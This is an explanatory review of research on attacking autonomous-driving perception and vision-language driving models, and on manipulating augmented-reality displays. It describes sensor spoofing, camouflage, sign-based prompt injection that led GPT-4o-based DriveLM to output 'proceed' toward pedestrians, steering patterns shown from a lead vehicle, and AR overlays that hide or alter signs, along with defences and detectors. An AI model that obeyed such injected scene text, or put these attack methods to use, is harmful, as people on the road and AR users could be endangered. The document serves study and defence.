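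The models resisted the radar attacks partly because they depended so little on radar. Zhou and colleagues explain that detection models commonly find candidate objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one. In such a design, radar may not help with an object the camera misses, even if the radar detects it clearly. The radar attacks were general disturbances, however, and an attack that concentrated on the radar points from one vehicle could do more damage.

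### Attacks on several sensors at once

An attacker can also try to fool both sensors at once. *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) tried this with a single physical object. An object's shape affects both how it looks on camera and where it reflects laser pulses, so the attacker can search for a shape that lowers both detectors' confidence. The attacker doesn't need to time or aim anything. Khan and colleagues classify it as a white-box hiding attack, and its tests included driving simulators and recorded data. An attacker without access to a carmaker's models would have to rely on the shape also working against both of that carmaker's detectors. Khan and colleagues also cite a 2024 attack that used objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together.

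A 2022 paper introduced frustum attacks, which exploit the way late fusion matches camera and LiDAR detections. A box in a camera image defines a frustum, a region of space that widens outward from the camera. An object anywhere inside it can produce a similar box, so the box does not fix the object's distance. If an attacker adds LiDAR points inside a real car's frustum but at a different distance, the false object can match the real car's box.

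For example, suppose a real car is 20 metres away and the attacker adds a false car of the same size at 15 metres. In the image, the false car's box is 20 ÷ 15 = 1.33 times as wide and as tall as the real car's. If the smaller box lies inside the larger, their overlap is 1 ÷ 1.33², or about 56% of the total area they cover. A system that requires 50% overlap would accept the match, although the distance is wrong by 5 metres. Comparing the LiDAR distance with radar or with a distance estimated from the images would make the attack harder. The real car's LiDAR points may also remain, in which case two LiDAR objects would match the same image box.

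Khan and colleagues proposed an attack on early fusion that combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR points. They tested it only in simulation, by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded image and adding a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data. The PointPillars detector detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 for a real car in the scene.

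The simulation did not include the infrared filters on car cameras, the loss of laser power over distance, or the timing that real LiDAR spoofing needs. Khan and colleagues do not claim that the attack would work physically. It is also unclear how much the camera image contributed, because they call PointPillars a fusion model in this test but list it elsewhere in the review as a detector that uses LiDAR data. If the version they ran used only LiDAR, the false points alone explain the result.

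The most realistic physical test of an attack used several cameras but no other type of sensor. Many recent systems combine images from cameras around the car into a bird's-eye view, a single map of the scene from above. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern that covers a whole vehicle so that it works from many angles. They adjusted the pattern to make the model's internal maps with and without the vehicle as similar as possible around the vehicle's position. Optimising over the whole map instead had almost no effect, because the vehicle occupied only about 3% of it.

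The team put the printed pattern on a full-size Audi and photographed it with six cameras. With the camouflage, three models that the pattern was not designed on missed a per-sample average of 51.18% of the vehicles they had detected in normal paint. An earlier camouflage averaged about 36% on the same models. The tests used 150 recorded samples for each paint scheme and did not include a tracker or a car that reacted to the detections. About half of the detections remained, and a tracker could use those to follow the vehicle.

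Adding cameras does not provide an independent check, because every camera records the same misleading paint. A LiDAR or radar would still receive reflections from the car's body, though Lyu and colleagues did not test either. They found that retraining the models on camouflaged vehicles helped. In simulation, one model's detection score fell from 0.618 to 0.191 under attack and recovered to 0.615 after retraining. Another model's score rose only from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for normal paint. The retraining used the same camouflage as the attack, so a new pattern might still fool the models.

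### Disagreement as an alarm

The case for fusion is that it makes attacks harder, even if it cannot make them impossible. Suppose an attacker can deceive a car's LiDAR on 90% of approaches and its camera on 50%. If the two attacks are independent, both succeed on only 45%. They also have to coincide, and Khan and colleagues assume that the camera and LiDAR effects of their combined attack must occur within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A car at 60 km/h travels 0.8 metres in 50 milliseconds, so a longer delay would put the two false objects in noticeably different places.

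Sato and colleagues are more sceptical of fusion, which they consider "far from being sufficient as a defense", because researchers have found ways to attack every common type of sensor, and each added sensor costs money and may create another target. Adding more LiDARs may not help much either. Interference discourages carmakers from overlapping LiDAR scans, so only one LiDAR may cover a given area, and an attacker could use several devices if necessary. These arguments do not show that a well-designed combination of camera, radar and LiDAR would have failed in their tests.

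Comparing sensors can also reveal an attack on one of them. Yahia and colleagues propose a monitor that would lower its confidence in a suspect detection or slow the car down when sensors conflict, such as when LiDAR detects an obstacle where the camera image shows nothing. A similar check already exists for attacks on a LiDAR system's estimate of its own position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used lasers to corrupt this estimate, then detected the attack by comparing the estimate with data from inertial sensors, which measure movement without using light. Inertial sensors cannot detect a pedestrian, however, so obstacle detection needs a camera or radar for comparison.

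False alarms are the main difficulty. A camera may miss a real obstacle in the dark while the LiDAR detects it, and a monitor that dismissed the obstacle as an attack would be dangerous. Attacks are also rare. Suppose a car passes 1,000 objects a day and its sensors disagree about one of them without any attack. If one car in 10,000 encounters an attack on a given day, only about one alarm in 10,000 comes from an attack. Braking hard at every alarm would cause more harm than it prevented.

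Slowing down gently is a more proportionate response. Reducing speed from 60 to 40 km/h shortens the braking distance from 20 metres to about 9. In Sato and colleagues' trials at 40 km/h, the Horizon's detector found the pedestrian in 24% of scans between 10 and 20 metres, despite the attack. At ten scans a second, that is about two detections. A car that had already slowed down could react to these in time if it did so without waiting for more. An attacker could still trigger the alarm to slow traffic.

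## Signs and patches that redirect AI driving models

A conventional sign reader matches what it sees to a fixed list of signs, so it can't interpret a sentence on a placard. Some newer driving models can, because they use vision-language models trained on huge amounts of text and images. Developers hope the general knowledge from this training will help a car in situations that its driving data barely covers, such as a worker directing traffic around a burst pipe. The ability to read text may also let a stranger give the car instructions with a printed sign.

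### From images to a decision

The research system DriveLM gives a vision-language model six camera images, three facing forward and three facing back, along with a series of questions about them. The first questions are about what is ahead and whether anyone is crossing. The last is about what the car should do, and the model answers with a simple action such as "brake" or "turn left".

A vision-language-action model also outputs the path the car should follow. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes this process in Alpamayo, NVIDIA's openly released family of driving models. The model receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. One network first generates a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because of the vehicle ahead. A second network then refines random noise into a path, using what the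 first network computed from the images, the prompt and the explanation.

In both designs, the model converts the images and the prompt into the same kind of internal vectors and processes them together:

output = language model (vision encoder (images), tokenizer (prompt))

The tokenizer splits the designer's prompt into short pieces of text, and the language model receives both these pieces and the images of the street as vectors. This structure doesn't mark which vectors are instructions and which are scenery, so the model has to learn the difference in training. If it learns that badly, words in the scene, such as those on a poster, can work as a prompt injection, which means instructions placed in a model's input so that it follows them instead of its user's or designer's. AI glasses that use such models have the same weakness.

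### A search over words and colours

A sign's colours can affect whether it redirects a driving model. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested DriveLM, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a scene with pedestrians crossing in front of the car and a one-word sign instructing the car to go ahead. The system correctly output a command to stop. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the word, it output a command to proceed.

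CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI" (AI that controls a physical machine), searches for signs that work:

maximise over s the number of scenes in which model (prompt, scene with sign s) = attacker's chosen action

Here s stands for the sign's text and colours. This black-box search uses only the model's answers. In the first stage, another language model proposes short commands, is told which ones worked, and proposes more. In the second stage, an optimiser tries combinations of command and colours, keeps the most successful and concentrates on similar ones.

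The search tests each sign on several scenes at once, because an attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will capture. In a task where a drone had to choose a safe roof to land on, signs tuned to a single image succeeded 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new ones. A sign tuned to many images succeeded on 73% of those images and 71% of new ones.

Burbano and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the open InternVL2.5 8B. The table shows how often each gave the attacker's chosen action, with and without the sign:

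| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, scenes used in the search | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| DriveLM, new scenes | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The effect on GPT-4o is large and persists in new scenes. InternVL often chose the attacker's action even without a sign, so in new scenes the sign raised the rate of that choice by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read could make the model easier to attack.

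The colour example could have been luck, since these models can give different outputs for the same input. Tests that removed one part of the method at a time are better evidence. In the drone task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen command in optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time, well-chosen commands in plain colours 26%, and the full method 73%. The wording mattered more than the colours, but the attack worked reliably only when both were chosen well.

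Another result suggests that the text may not need to mean anything. In a case study from the *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), optimised strings of meaningless characters disrupted driving models more than real words did. The attack also blurred key objects, and the report concludes that it worked mainly by visual distraction. The two findings are compatible if clutter is enough to cause a wrong answer but causing a particular action requires a command the model can interpret.

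### The robot car

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues used a small robot car and blocked its way with a second robot, so the correct command was "stop". They printed the optimised signs and photographed the scene from the robot's camera in different positions and lighting. The success rates therefore appear to count the model's commands rather than collisions. For the comparison without an attack, they removed the signs. A harmless sign in the same place would have shown how much of the effect came from the command on the sign.

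In its explanation, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead, read the sign and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Unlike a detector that misses a pedestrian, the model had recognised the hazard, but it gave the sign more weight.

The DriveLM figures come from separate sets of images from a public driving dataset, and the models' answers did not control a car. The only closed-loop test Burbano and colleagues describe in detail involved the drone, in a simulator. It always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the unsafe one in 92% of runs. Both models date from 2024 and neither was trained specifically for driving, so newer or specialised models may respond differently.

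### What the attacker has to know

Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system prompt, the designer's standing instructions to the model. They argue that prompts often appear in product documentation or leak. This assumption is realistic for Alpamayo, because *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reproduces its system prompt from code that NVIDIA published. A carmaker that builds on the model could still write its own prompt.

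Knowing the prompt can help an attacker a great deal. In a third task, a drone looked for a particular police force's patrol car, and the attacker used the description in the prompt to label a civilian car to match. Burbano and colleagues did not measure how well the search works without the prompt.

The attacker also has to test many images on the target model. Anyone can do this with GPT-4o, but a carmaker's private model may be accessible only through the car. The researchers report that their signs transfer to new images. They optimised signs for GPT-4o and InternVL separately, so their results do not show whether a sign designed on a public model would work on an unknown one.

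People may notice a sign they can read. Commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in examples with DriveLM, and using these languages would make the attack less obvious to some passers-by. An attacker could also use a display that can be taken away afterwards.

### Corrupted text inside the car

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked the typed prompts given to Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 and left the camera images unchanged. The attacker could change capital letters, scramble words and add wrong characters, but could not insert new commands or see inside the model.

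In closed-loop simulation, the researchers corrupted the text at random at every step. The attack on the path succeeded in 36 of 50 recorded driving clips (72%) for Alpamayo 1 and 24 of 50 (48%) for Alpamayo 1.5. An attack counted as successful, even without a crash, if the car's deviation from the reference route exceeded its deviation in a clean run by more than a set amount for some stretch of the drive. For Alpamayo 1, successful attacks added only about three or four collisions.

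Some of the successes may be due to chance, because small differences between simulated drives can grow, and two clean runs might also drift far enough apart to count as a success. Comparing pairs of clean runs would show how often that happens. In a separate test on single scenes, the attacker could try up to 100 corruptions and keep the best, but this pushed the path at least a metre further off in only 34% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for version 1.5. The higher closed-loop rates probably reflect both errors that build up over a drive and the different definition of success.

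The stated reasoning changed more easily than the path. With up to 100 tries, the attacker substantially changed Alpamayo 1's overall explanation in 84% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5's in 42%. But changes in the explanation were only weakly correlated with changes in the path, and either one sometimes changed a lot while the other stayed nearly the same. When attacks changed Alpamayo 1's explanation, the model's predicted collision rate fell slightly on average. An engineer or a safety monitor therefore cannot assume that a sensible explanation means a safe path.

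Corrupted text also made Alpamayo 1's explanation at least twice as long in 25% of scenes. Longer explanations take proportionally longer to produce, so the car would react later.

The attacker's access to the text is the least plausible part of the scenario. Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that faulty speech recognition or an in-car dialogue system could corrupt it, but the text in their main tests appears to be the model's default prompt, which a carmaker would normally store in the car's software. An attacker who can alter the prompt there can probably do more harm in other ways. Navigation commands, which Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts, are a more plausible target, and corrupting them had similar effects.

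The defence is a short program that converts the text to lower case, removes stray symbols and corrects words against a small vocabulary. It cut the attack's success rate against Alpamayo 1's overall explanation from 84% to 43% with almost no delay, but it does not protect against words on a sign.

Both Alpamayo models largely ignored malicious instructions in cleanly typed text, and Alpamayo 1's path error was slightly lower with these instructions than with a neutral prompt. But a single sentence inserted into the prompt could make the models in *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) abandon the driving task and reply with nonsense. Whether a driving model follows malicious instructions seems to depend heavily on how its developers built and trained it.

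### Steering from the vehicle in front

Attackers can also redirect a driving model without using words. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, an attack in which a vehicle with a screen on its back drives ahead of the victim's car. The screen shows patterns that alter the car's steering. The attacker aims to bring the car to a chosen destination while it drives normally enough that a passenger may not notice.

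The attacker prepares several patterns in advance, each intended to produce a different steering angle. The calculation has two opposing parts:

minimise over the pattern, maximise over the surroundings: L (target path, model's path)

The loss L is small when the model's path matches the attacker's target. One part of the optimization searches for the background and navigation signals that weaken the pattern most, and the other adjusts the pattern to work despite them. During the drive, a rear-facing camera tracks the victim vehicle. If the vehicle drifts from the attacker's route, the software switches to a pattern that should steer it back.

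In the CARLA simulator, JackZebra diverted the car to within 6 metres of the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving models, SimLingo and TCP. SimLingo includes a language model and TCP does not, so the attack does not depend on a car's ability to read or reason.

After the pattern changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time with SimLingo and about 78% with TCP. Chance alone might give about 50%, so the patterns probably had an effect. However, the victim may have been diverted partly because it was following the lead vehicle. Sun and colleagues do not report a simulation with the same lead vehicle and a blank screen, so it is unclear how much this contributed.

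The lead vehicle stayed about 12 metres ahead, which at 50 km/h is a gap of less than 0.9 seconds. A car that kept a two-second gap would be 28 metres back, and the screen would look less than half as wide. The attack failed in some simulations with heavy rain or a low sun.

The attacker needs the victim's model or one that behaves similarly. In a limited transfer test, Sun and colleagues designed patterns on one version of TCP and used them against two related versions on four routes. The attacked versions followed 79% to 100% of each diverted route. All three versions process images with the same type of network, so the test provides little evidence about whether the attack would work on an unknown commercial model.

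The physical test used toy cars indoors. A phone displayed the patterns, and the TCP model steered the victim car. In one room, the "left" pattern turned the wheels left by an average of 20.5 degrees, and the "right" pattern turned them right by 13.1 degrees. Without a pattern, the average was 1.4 degrees. This is clearer evidence that the patterns can steer a model, though on a very small scale.

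A filter that smooths high-contrast areas of the image reduced successful diversions of TCP on 14 short routes from 13 to 9. Checking the car's position against its planned route may be more effective, because a robotaxi that drives straight where it should have turned left is soon measurably off course, whatever its cameras show. Sun and colleagues recommend defences that compare the camera's view with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors.

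### One patch against several models

To study transfer attacks, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, designed patches on three research models and tested each patch on all three. In one simulated scene, a car approached a pedestrian on a crossing, with the patch on a bus shelter. The table shows how often each model recommended the attacker's unsafe action:

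| Patch designed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Fernandez and colleagues measure transfer by dividing a patch's success on another model by its success on the model it was designed for. They report rates of 73% to 91% for the crossing and similar rates for a motorway scene. But the published figure of 85% for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive does not follow from their formula. Dividing 72.1 by 71.7 gives 101%, which means the patch lost no effectiveness on OmniDrive.

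The correction matters because they attribute transfer mainly to shared vision encoders, the networks that convert images into vectors. Dolphins and LeapVAD use similar encoders, while OmniDrive's different encoder supposedly protects it partially. The corrected figure makes OmniDrive the most exposed to transferred patches instead of the least. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026), which extends attacks to sequences of video frames, repeats the shared-encoder explanation. The data support the finding that patches transfer, but not this explanation.

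Combining the three models' answers did not solve the problem, as the attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time.

A companion study by the same group, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), looked at what the models wrote. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without a patch. With a patch, it mentioned the pedestrian in 21% and produced fluent descriptions of a clear road. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames under attack but recommended the unsafe action in 68%, so in some frames it must have done both. The errors lasted six to eight sampled frames in a row, or about three seconds, which is longer than the two seconds for which a typical tracker keeps an object it no longer detects.

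These success rates are surprisingly high for such small patches. At the decisive moment, 10 metres from the crossing, the patch spanned 5% to 7% of the image's width and covered less than 1% of its area. In Burbano and colleagues' drone task, an ordinary patch covering 5.5% of the area succeeded only 10% of the time. The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not contradict each other, but the gap is a good reason to repeat the driving experiments independently. Both Fernandez studies call their tests closed-loop, but they describe sampling frames from simulated drives and scoring the models' recommendations, and they do not report collisions.

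*Off the Rails* (2026) tested whether patches work simply because they are large and distracting, using recorded driving data and four planning models that output paths. On one drive, an optimised patch succeeded against all four models, while a random texture caused no consistent harm. The optimised patches mainly caused frontal collisions and did not send the car off the road or into the wrong lane.

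### Common sense in rare situations

Engineers cannot write a rule for every situation on the road. Uber's software in Tempe had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and in November 2026 Waymo recalled cars that had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A driving model that can reason from general knowledge might cope with some situations its engineers never considered, which is a serious argument for such models.

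CHAI exploits the ability to act on unofficial text, which is part of what makes AI driving models useful. A car that ignored all such text would also ignore a handwritten warning about a flooded road, so Burbano and colleagues reject blanket filtering. They also point out that a car cannot check the identity of everyone who might legitimately direct it on a public street. They propose instead that the model assess whether an instruction is appropriate given the rest of the scene.

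Current models can follow misleading text and ignore real signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of a misleading advert and drove past a real "Road Closed" sign. With the paper's defence, which is designed to separate helpful text from misleading text, the car stopped at the closed road.

None of these attack studies measures how many crashes common-sense reasoning would prevent, so they don't show whether the benefit outweighs the new risk. They do show that some of the models are far from driving safely even without an attacker. With no patch present, the three models in the Fernandez studies recommended the unsafe action in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. At two recommendations a second, a 5% error rate means an unsafe recommendation about every ten seconds in the hazardous scenes the researchers chose.

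A model with that error rate would need an independent safety system even without attacks, and that system could also limit some of them. Automatic emergency braking that relies on radar or LiDAR does not process text, so a written command would not stop it from braking for a pedestrian. But emergency braking would not prevent a wrong turn onto a clear road, a needless stop or a diversion like JackZebra's. None of the studies describes testing a driving model together with such a system.

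None of them tested a production vehicle either. The evidence comes from recorded images, simulators and small robots, and the companion study lists trials on a closed course as important future work. It is therefore unknown whether any car on sale would follow a command on a roadside sign. Alpamayo, the tested model closest to a commercial system, mostly did not follow malicious instructions in its typed prompt, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues did not test it with signs.

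## Virtual content that changes what an AR user sees

In what researchers call a perceptual manipulation attack, an AR app targets the user's own recognition. It can cover a hazard, change a character or add a false object, and the user acts on what the display shows. Only that user sees the change, whereas anyone in the street can see a printed sign that redirects a driving model. Many of these researchers write "mixed reality" instead of "augmented reality", but they study the same kinds of device.

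### What the app has to see and draw

The attacker needs little special access. Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, assume the attack comes from an ordinary app on a headset whose operating system and sensors work correctly. The app cannot alter what other apps draw, but it can draw any object or text and control where and when it appears. If the platform permits, it can also read the headset's camera images and depth measurements.

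The information the app needs about the user's surroundings depends on the attack. To make one digit on an unfamiliar sign look like another, the app has to find the digit, read it and track it as the user's head moves, which in practice requires camera images. To display a false obstacle, it needs only the position of the floor, which AR platforms give to apps for ordinary tracking. An app made for one building could use a stored map to cover a fire-exit sign without receiving any image of the sign.

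Attackers can also get malicious code into an honest app. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) assume that an assistant app has been compromised but still has its permissions and the user's trust. They built four attacks for Apple's Vision Pro using only the platform's standard programming interfaces. On Meta's headsets, an app can change the brightness and edge colours of the user's view of the room without special privileges. In *CAESAR*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built these changes into simulated search-and-rescue missions, but their user study tested only delays between an action and its display.

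What an app can hide depends on the display. A video-passthrough headset, such as the Vision Pro or Meta's Quest 3, films the surroundings and shows the video on its screens, so software can replace any part of the view. AR on a phone works the same way. Wang, Yao and colleagues cite SwitchAR, a 2025 experiment that secretly replaced the whole live view with a 3D reconstruction of the scene. None of the 20 participants spontaneously noticed the switch.

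Transparent glasses let in light from the real world, which Virtual Reality News describes as a structural limit. Most can add light but cannot block it. Suppose the white part of a sign sends 100 units of light to the eye and its black digits send 5. Drawing a black line on the white part has no effect, because the display produces black by adding no light. Adding a haze of 100 units over the whole sign raises the white part to 200 and the digits to 105, so the digits are fainter but still readable. To erase them, the glasses would have to add 95 units to the digits alone and keep that light aligned with them as the head moves. White characters on a dark sign are easier to change, because the attacker can add strokes of light.

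Most of the experiments below used passthrough headsets or phones, so they probably overstate what an app could hide on transparent glasses.

### Seven ways to change a scene's meaning

The most detailed work on detecting these attacks comes from Yanming Xiu and Maria Gorlatova at Duke University. In *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, they sort manipulations by format and purpose. The format is a character, a phrase or a pattern, which covers arrows, symbols and colours. To define the purpose, they compare the set of information in the raw scene, R, with the set in the augmented scene, A:

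- Replacement: R and A have the same number of items, but at least one item has a different meaning.
- Obfuscation: A ⊂ R, so the user loses something that the real scene contains.
- Extra wrong information: R ⊂ A, and at least one added item contradicts the real scene.

This gives nine combinations. Xiu and Gorlatova drop two (hiding a single character and adding a single character) because a lone character rarely means anything. Character manipulation must also keep the number of characters the same, so turning a "5" into "50" counts as changing a phrase.

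They then built AR-VIM, a dataset of 452 pairs of short videos from 202 scenes. Each pair shows the same scene with and without virtual content. In 241 pairs the content is an attack, and in 211 it is harmless but often looks similar, such as a patch that misses the sign it would have covered. The last column gives the accuracy of VIM-Sense, their detection system, on attacks and harmless content together:

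| Manipulation | Example | Attack / harmless pairs | VIM-Sense accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character replacement | Exit "3" becomes "8" | 32 / 32 | 85.9% |
| Phrase replacement | "Traces of nuts" becomes "traces of milk" | 34 / 28 | 95.2% |
| Phrase obfuscation | Patch covers the "30" on a speed-limit sign | 31 / 27 | 86.2% |
| Extra phrase | Text invites parking beside a no-parking sign | 40 / 40 | 92.5% |
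| Pattern replacement | One-way arrow points the other way | 39 / 28 | 92.5% |
| Pattern obfuscation | Patch covers an electrical warning symbol | 31 / 28 | 91.5% |
| Extra pattern | False U-turn sign appears | 34 / 28 | 77.4% |

About two-thirds of the pairs show a phone's view of a large monitor displaying pictures, some of them AI-generated. The researchers recorded the other 145 pairs in real places with a Quest 3. They asked 26 people to rate a sample of the videos, and the average agreement with the labels was 4.53 out of 5. The raters knew someone had added virtual content, so their ratings support the labels but do not show that the attacks would fool an unsuspecting user.

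### How VIM-Sense compares the two views

VIM-Sense runs text recognition on the raw and augmented images and adds the text to the prompt for its vision-language model, which then compares the two images. The model describes the real scene and the virtual content, assesses how the virtual content affects the real information, and then determines whether that content could mislead or harm the user.

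With GPT-4o as the model, VIM-Sense correctly classified 402 of the 452 pairs, or 88.94%. It caught 215 of the 241 attacks and raised false alarms on 24 of the 211 harmless pairs. Text recognition contributed only nine of the correct answers. The step-by-step questions contributed much more, since accuracy fell to 62.83% when both were removed. An open model small enough to run on modest hardware scored 54.65%, close to chance.

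More than half of the pairs in AR-VIM are attacks, but attacks would be rare in daily use. If one overlay in 1,000 were malicious and the false-alarm rate stayed at 24 in 211, VIM-Sense would raise about 114 false alarms for every attack, caught or missed. Ordinary overlays may cause fewer, since the researchers designed many of AR-VIM's harmless overlays to resemble attacks. Even so, a user who receives dozens of false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

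VIM-Sense responded an average of 7.07 seconds after the content appeared. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 9.9 metres, and a cyclist at 20 km/h covers 39 metres. The walker would cross a two-lane road 7 metres wide in five seconds, so an app that covered a warning at the kerb would do its harm before VIM-Sense responded. Walking 10 metres in the wrong direction matters little to someone following a false arrow through a station. Xiu and Gorlatova likewise consider the delay acceptable for indoor navigation, but perhaps too long for AR-assisted driving.

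They also ran 30 trials on a phone, where the delay averaged 7.17 seconds from when the user pressed a button to request a check. Someone who believes an altered sign has no reason to press the button, so a practical system would have to check new content automatically, as the version for recorded video did.

### Making an obstruction transparent

A system that looks only for covered objects can respond faster, because it does not have to work out what a scene means. *ViDDAR*, also from Gorlatova's group, raises an alarm if:

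covered pixels of the key object ÷ all pixels of the key object ≥ 0.25

Fading the overlay does little harm after a false alarm, because a legitimate navigation arrow stays visible. *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience* (Xiu, 2025) describes a version that runs on a Quest 3.

ViDDAR was correct on 92.15% of 306 image pairs. Supplying the key object in advance raised this only to 93.14%, so identifying that object was not the main source of error. Detection took 533 milliseconds, long enough for a pedestrian to travel 0.7 metres and a cyclist 3 metres. This delay appears to exclude the time needed to query the vision-language model for the key object, a step the user currently has to start by hand.

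An attacker who knew the rule could stay below the threshold. For example, the number on a speed-limit sign may fill less than a quarter of the sign, so a patch could hide it without triggering an alarm. ViDDAR also prompts the model for only one key object, so it does not check whether virtual content hides a second hazard in the same scene. When the researchers prompted the model for every important object instead, accuracy fell to 88.89% because the system raised more false alarms.

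ViDDAR uses a slower check for content that misleads without covering anything, such as a virtual plant that makes a smart speaker look like a flowerpot. The check took 9.62 seconds and was right 82.46% of the time, and about a quarter of its alarms were false.

A later system, CADAR, tracks objects and their relationships across video frames and flags sudden changes. In *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025), it identified the type of attack with 80.1% accuracy, against 69.4% for Gemini 2.5. The comparison is uneven because the researchers scored CADAR on single frames and Gemini on whole videos. CADAR also needs frames from before the attack begins. Its accuracy on altered text was about 80% with 11 earlier frames but about 55% with three, so it would probably perform poorly on a sign that the app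 altered before the user first looked at it.

### Detecting contradictions without the raw view

VIM-Sense and ViDDAR need the raw view, but a detector running as an ordinary app may have access only to the final view, which already includes every app's content. Xiu and colleagues therefore tested whether vision-language models could detect virtual items that contradict each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside text indicating that the toilet is on the right.

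Their benchmark, ContrAR, has 312 videos recorded with a Quest 3, half of them contradictory, so guessing would score 50%. Each model saw either the middle frame of a video or its first, middle and last frames:

| Model | Accuracy, one frame | Accuracy, three frames | Delay, one frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.1% | 85.6% | 19.3 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 86.5% | 11.5 s |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 84.6% | 5.9 s |
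| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 76.6% | 14.3 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 71.5% | 9.9 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 68.6% | 16.6 s |
| Grok 4 | 68.3% | 64.7% | 27.8 s |
| Grok 2 Vision | 64.7% | 66.0% | 4.7 s |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.3% | 64.1% | 13.5 s |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 58.0% | 59.0% | 4.1 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 58.0% | 7.1 s |

GPT-5 had the highest score, but a cyclist would travel 107 metres before the model answered. GPT-4o with three frames was less accurate but took only 7.3 seconds. Extra frames helped seven of the models and hurt the other four. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

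Some of the low scores may come from the wording of the test. The videos' labels record whether the virtual items contradict each other, but the researchers asked each model whether the content could cause misunderstanding, distraction or harm, which is a broader question. A cautious model could answer yes for a scene with no contradiction and be marked wrong.

The approach also cannot detect an attack that adds a single false sign with no other virtual content to contradict it. Better models would not help, because the approach works by finding contradictions.

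### What people notice

*Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) provides the first detailed evidence of how people react. The researchers told 21 participants, aged 20 to 28, that the study was about wearing a headset while doing tasks. The headset was a Quest 2 with an attached camera for passthrough.

In the first task, participants had to click as soon as a red box on a real monitor turned green. The headset sometimes drew a virtual box in front of it, which the researchers made partly transparent and slightly misaligned so that participants could still see the real one. When a false green box appeared over the red one, 15 of the 21 participants clicked early. Nobody had done so in 168 attempts without virtual content. A false red box over a green one slowed 16 participants. Even a virtual box of the correct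 colour delayed 14, which suggests that surprise explains part of the effect.

The second task tested memory for a sequence of flashing buttons. When the headset played distracting sounds during the fourth level, 12 participants failed that level, compared with two in the round without sounds. Seven of the 20 people whose interviews survived at first mistook a virtual sound for a real one.

In the third task, participants counted red playing cards that floated in front of them while a monitor behind the cards showed a message asking them to raise a hand. The message grew larger and finally flashed. Two people responded at once, and 13 responded only after the cards had gone. The researchers had told 16 participants to stay aware of their surroundings, but ten of them still missed the message until the cards had gone. The cards showed nothing false, so a legitimate but absorbing app could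 have the same effect.

Fourteen of the 20 interviewees initially attributed the strange content in the first two tasks to glitches, and some thought it was there to help them. Ten guessed that it was a deliberate part of the study, but the attacks affected them too. Past attacks also slowed participants when nothing was wrong. The participants were mostly young people with technical backgrounds, and the study took place in a laboratory. Because the researchers compared the attacks to a condition without virtual content, the study cannot separate the effect of malicious content from that of any unexpected overlay.

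Later studies used more realistic tasks. *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) describes a miniature city on a corkboard, where users steer a toy car while a Quest 3 headset alters the signs they see. In a pilot, the researchers asked three people to drive to the hotel. Two did not notice that the app had changed the hospital's label to "hotel", and drove to the hospital.

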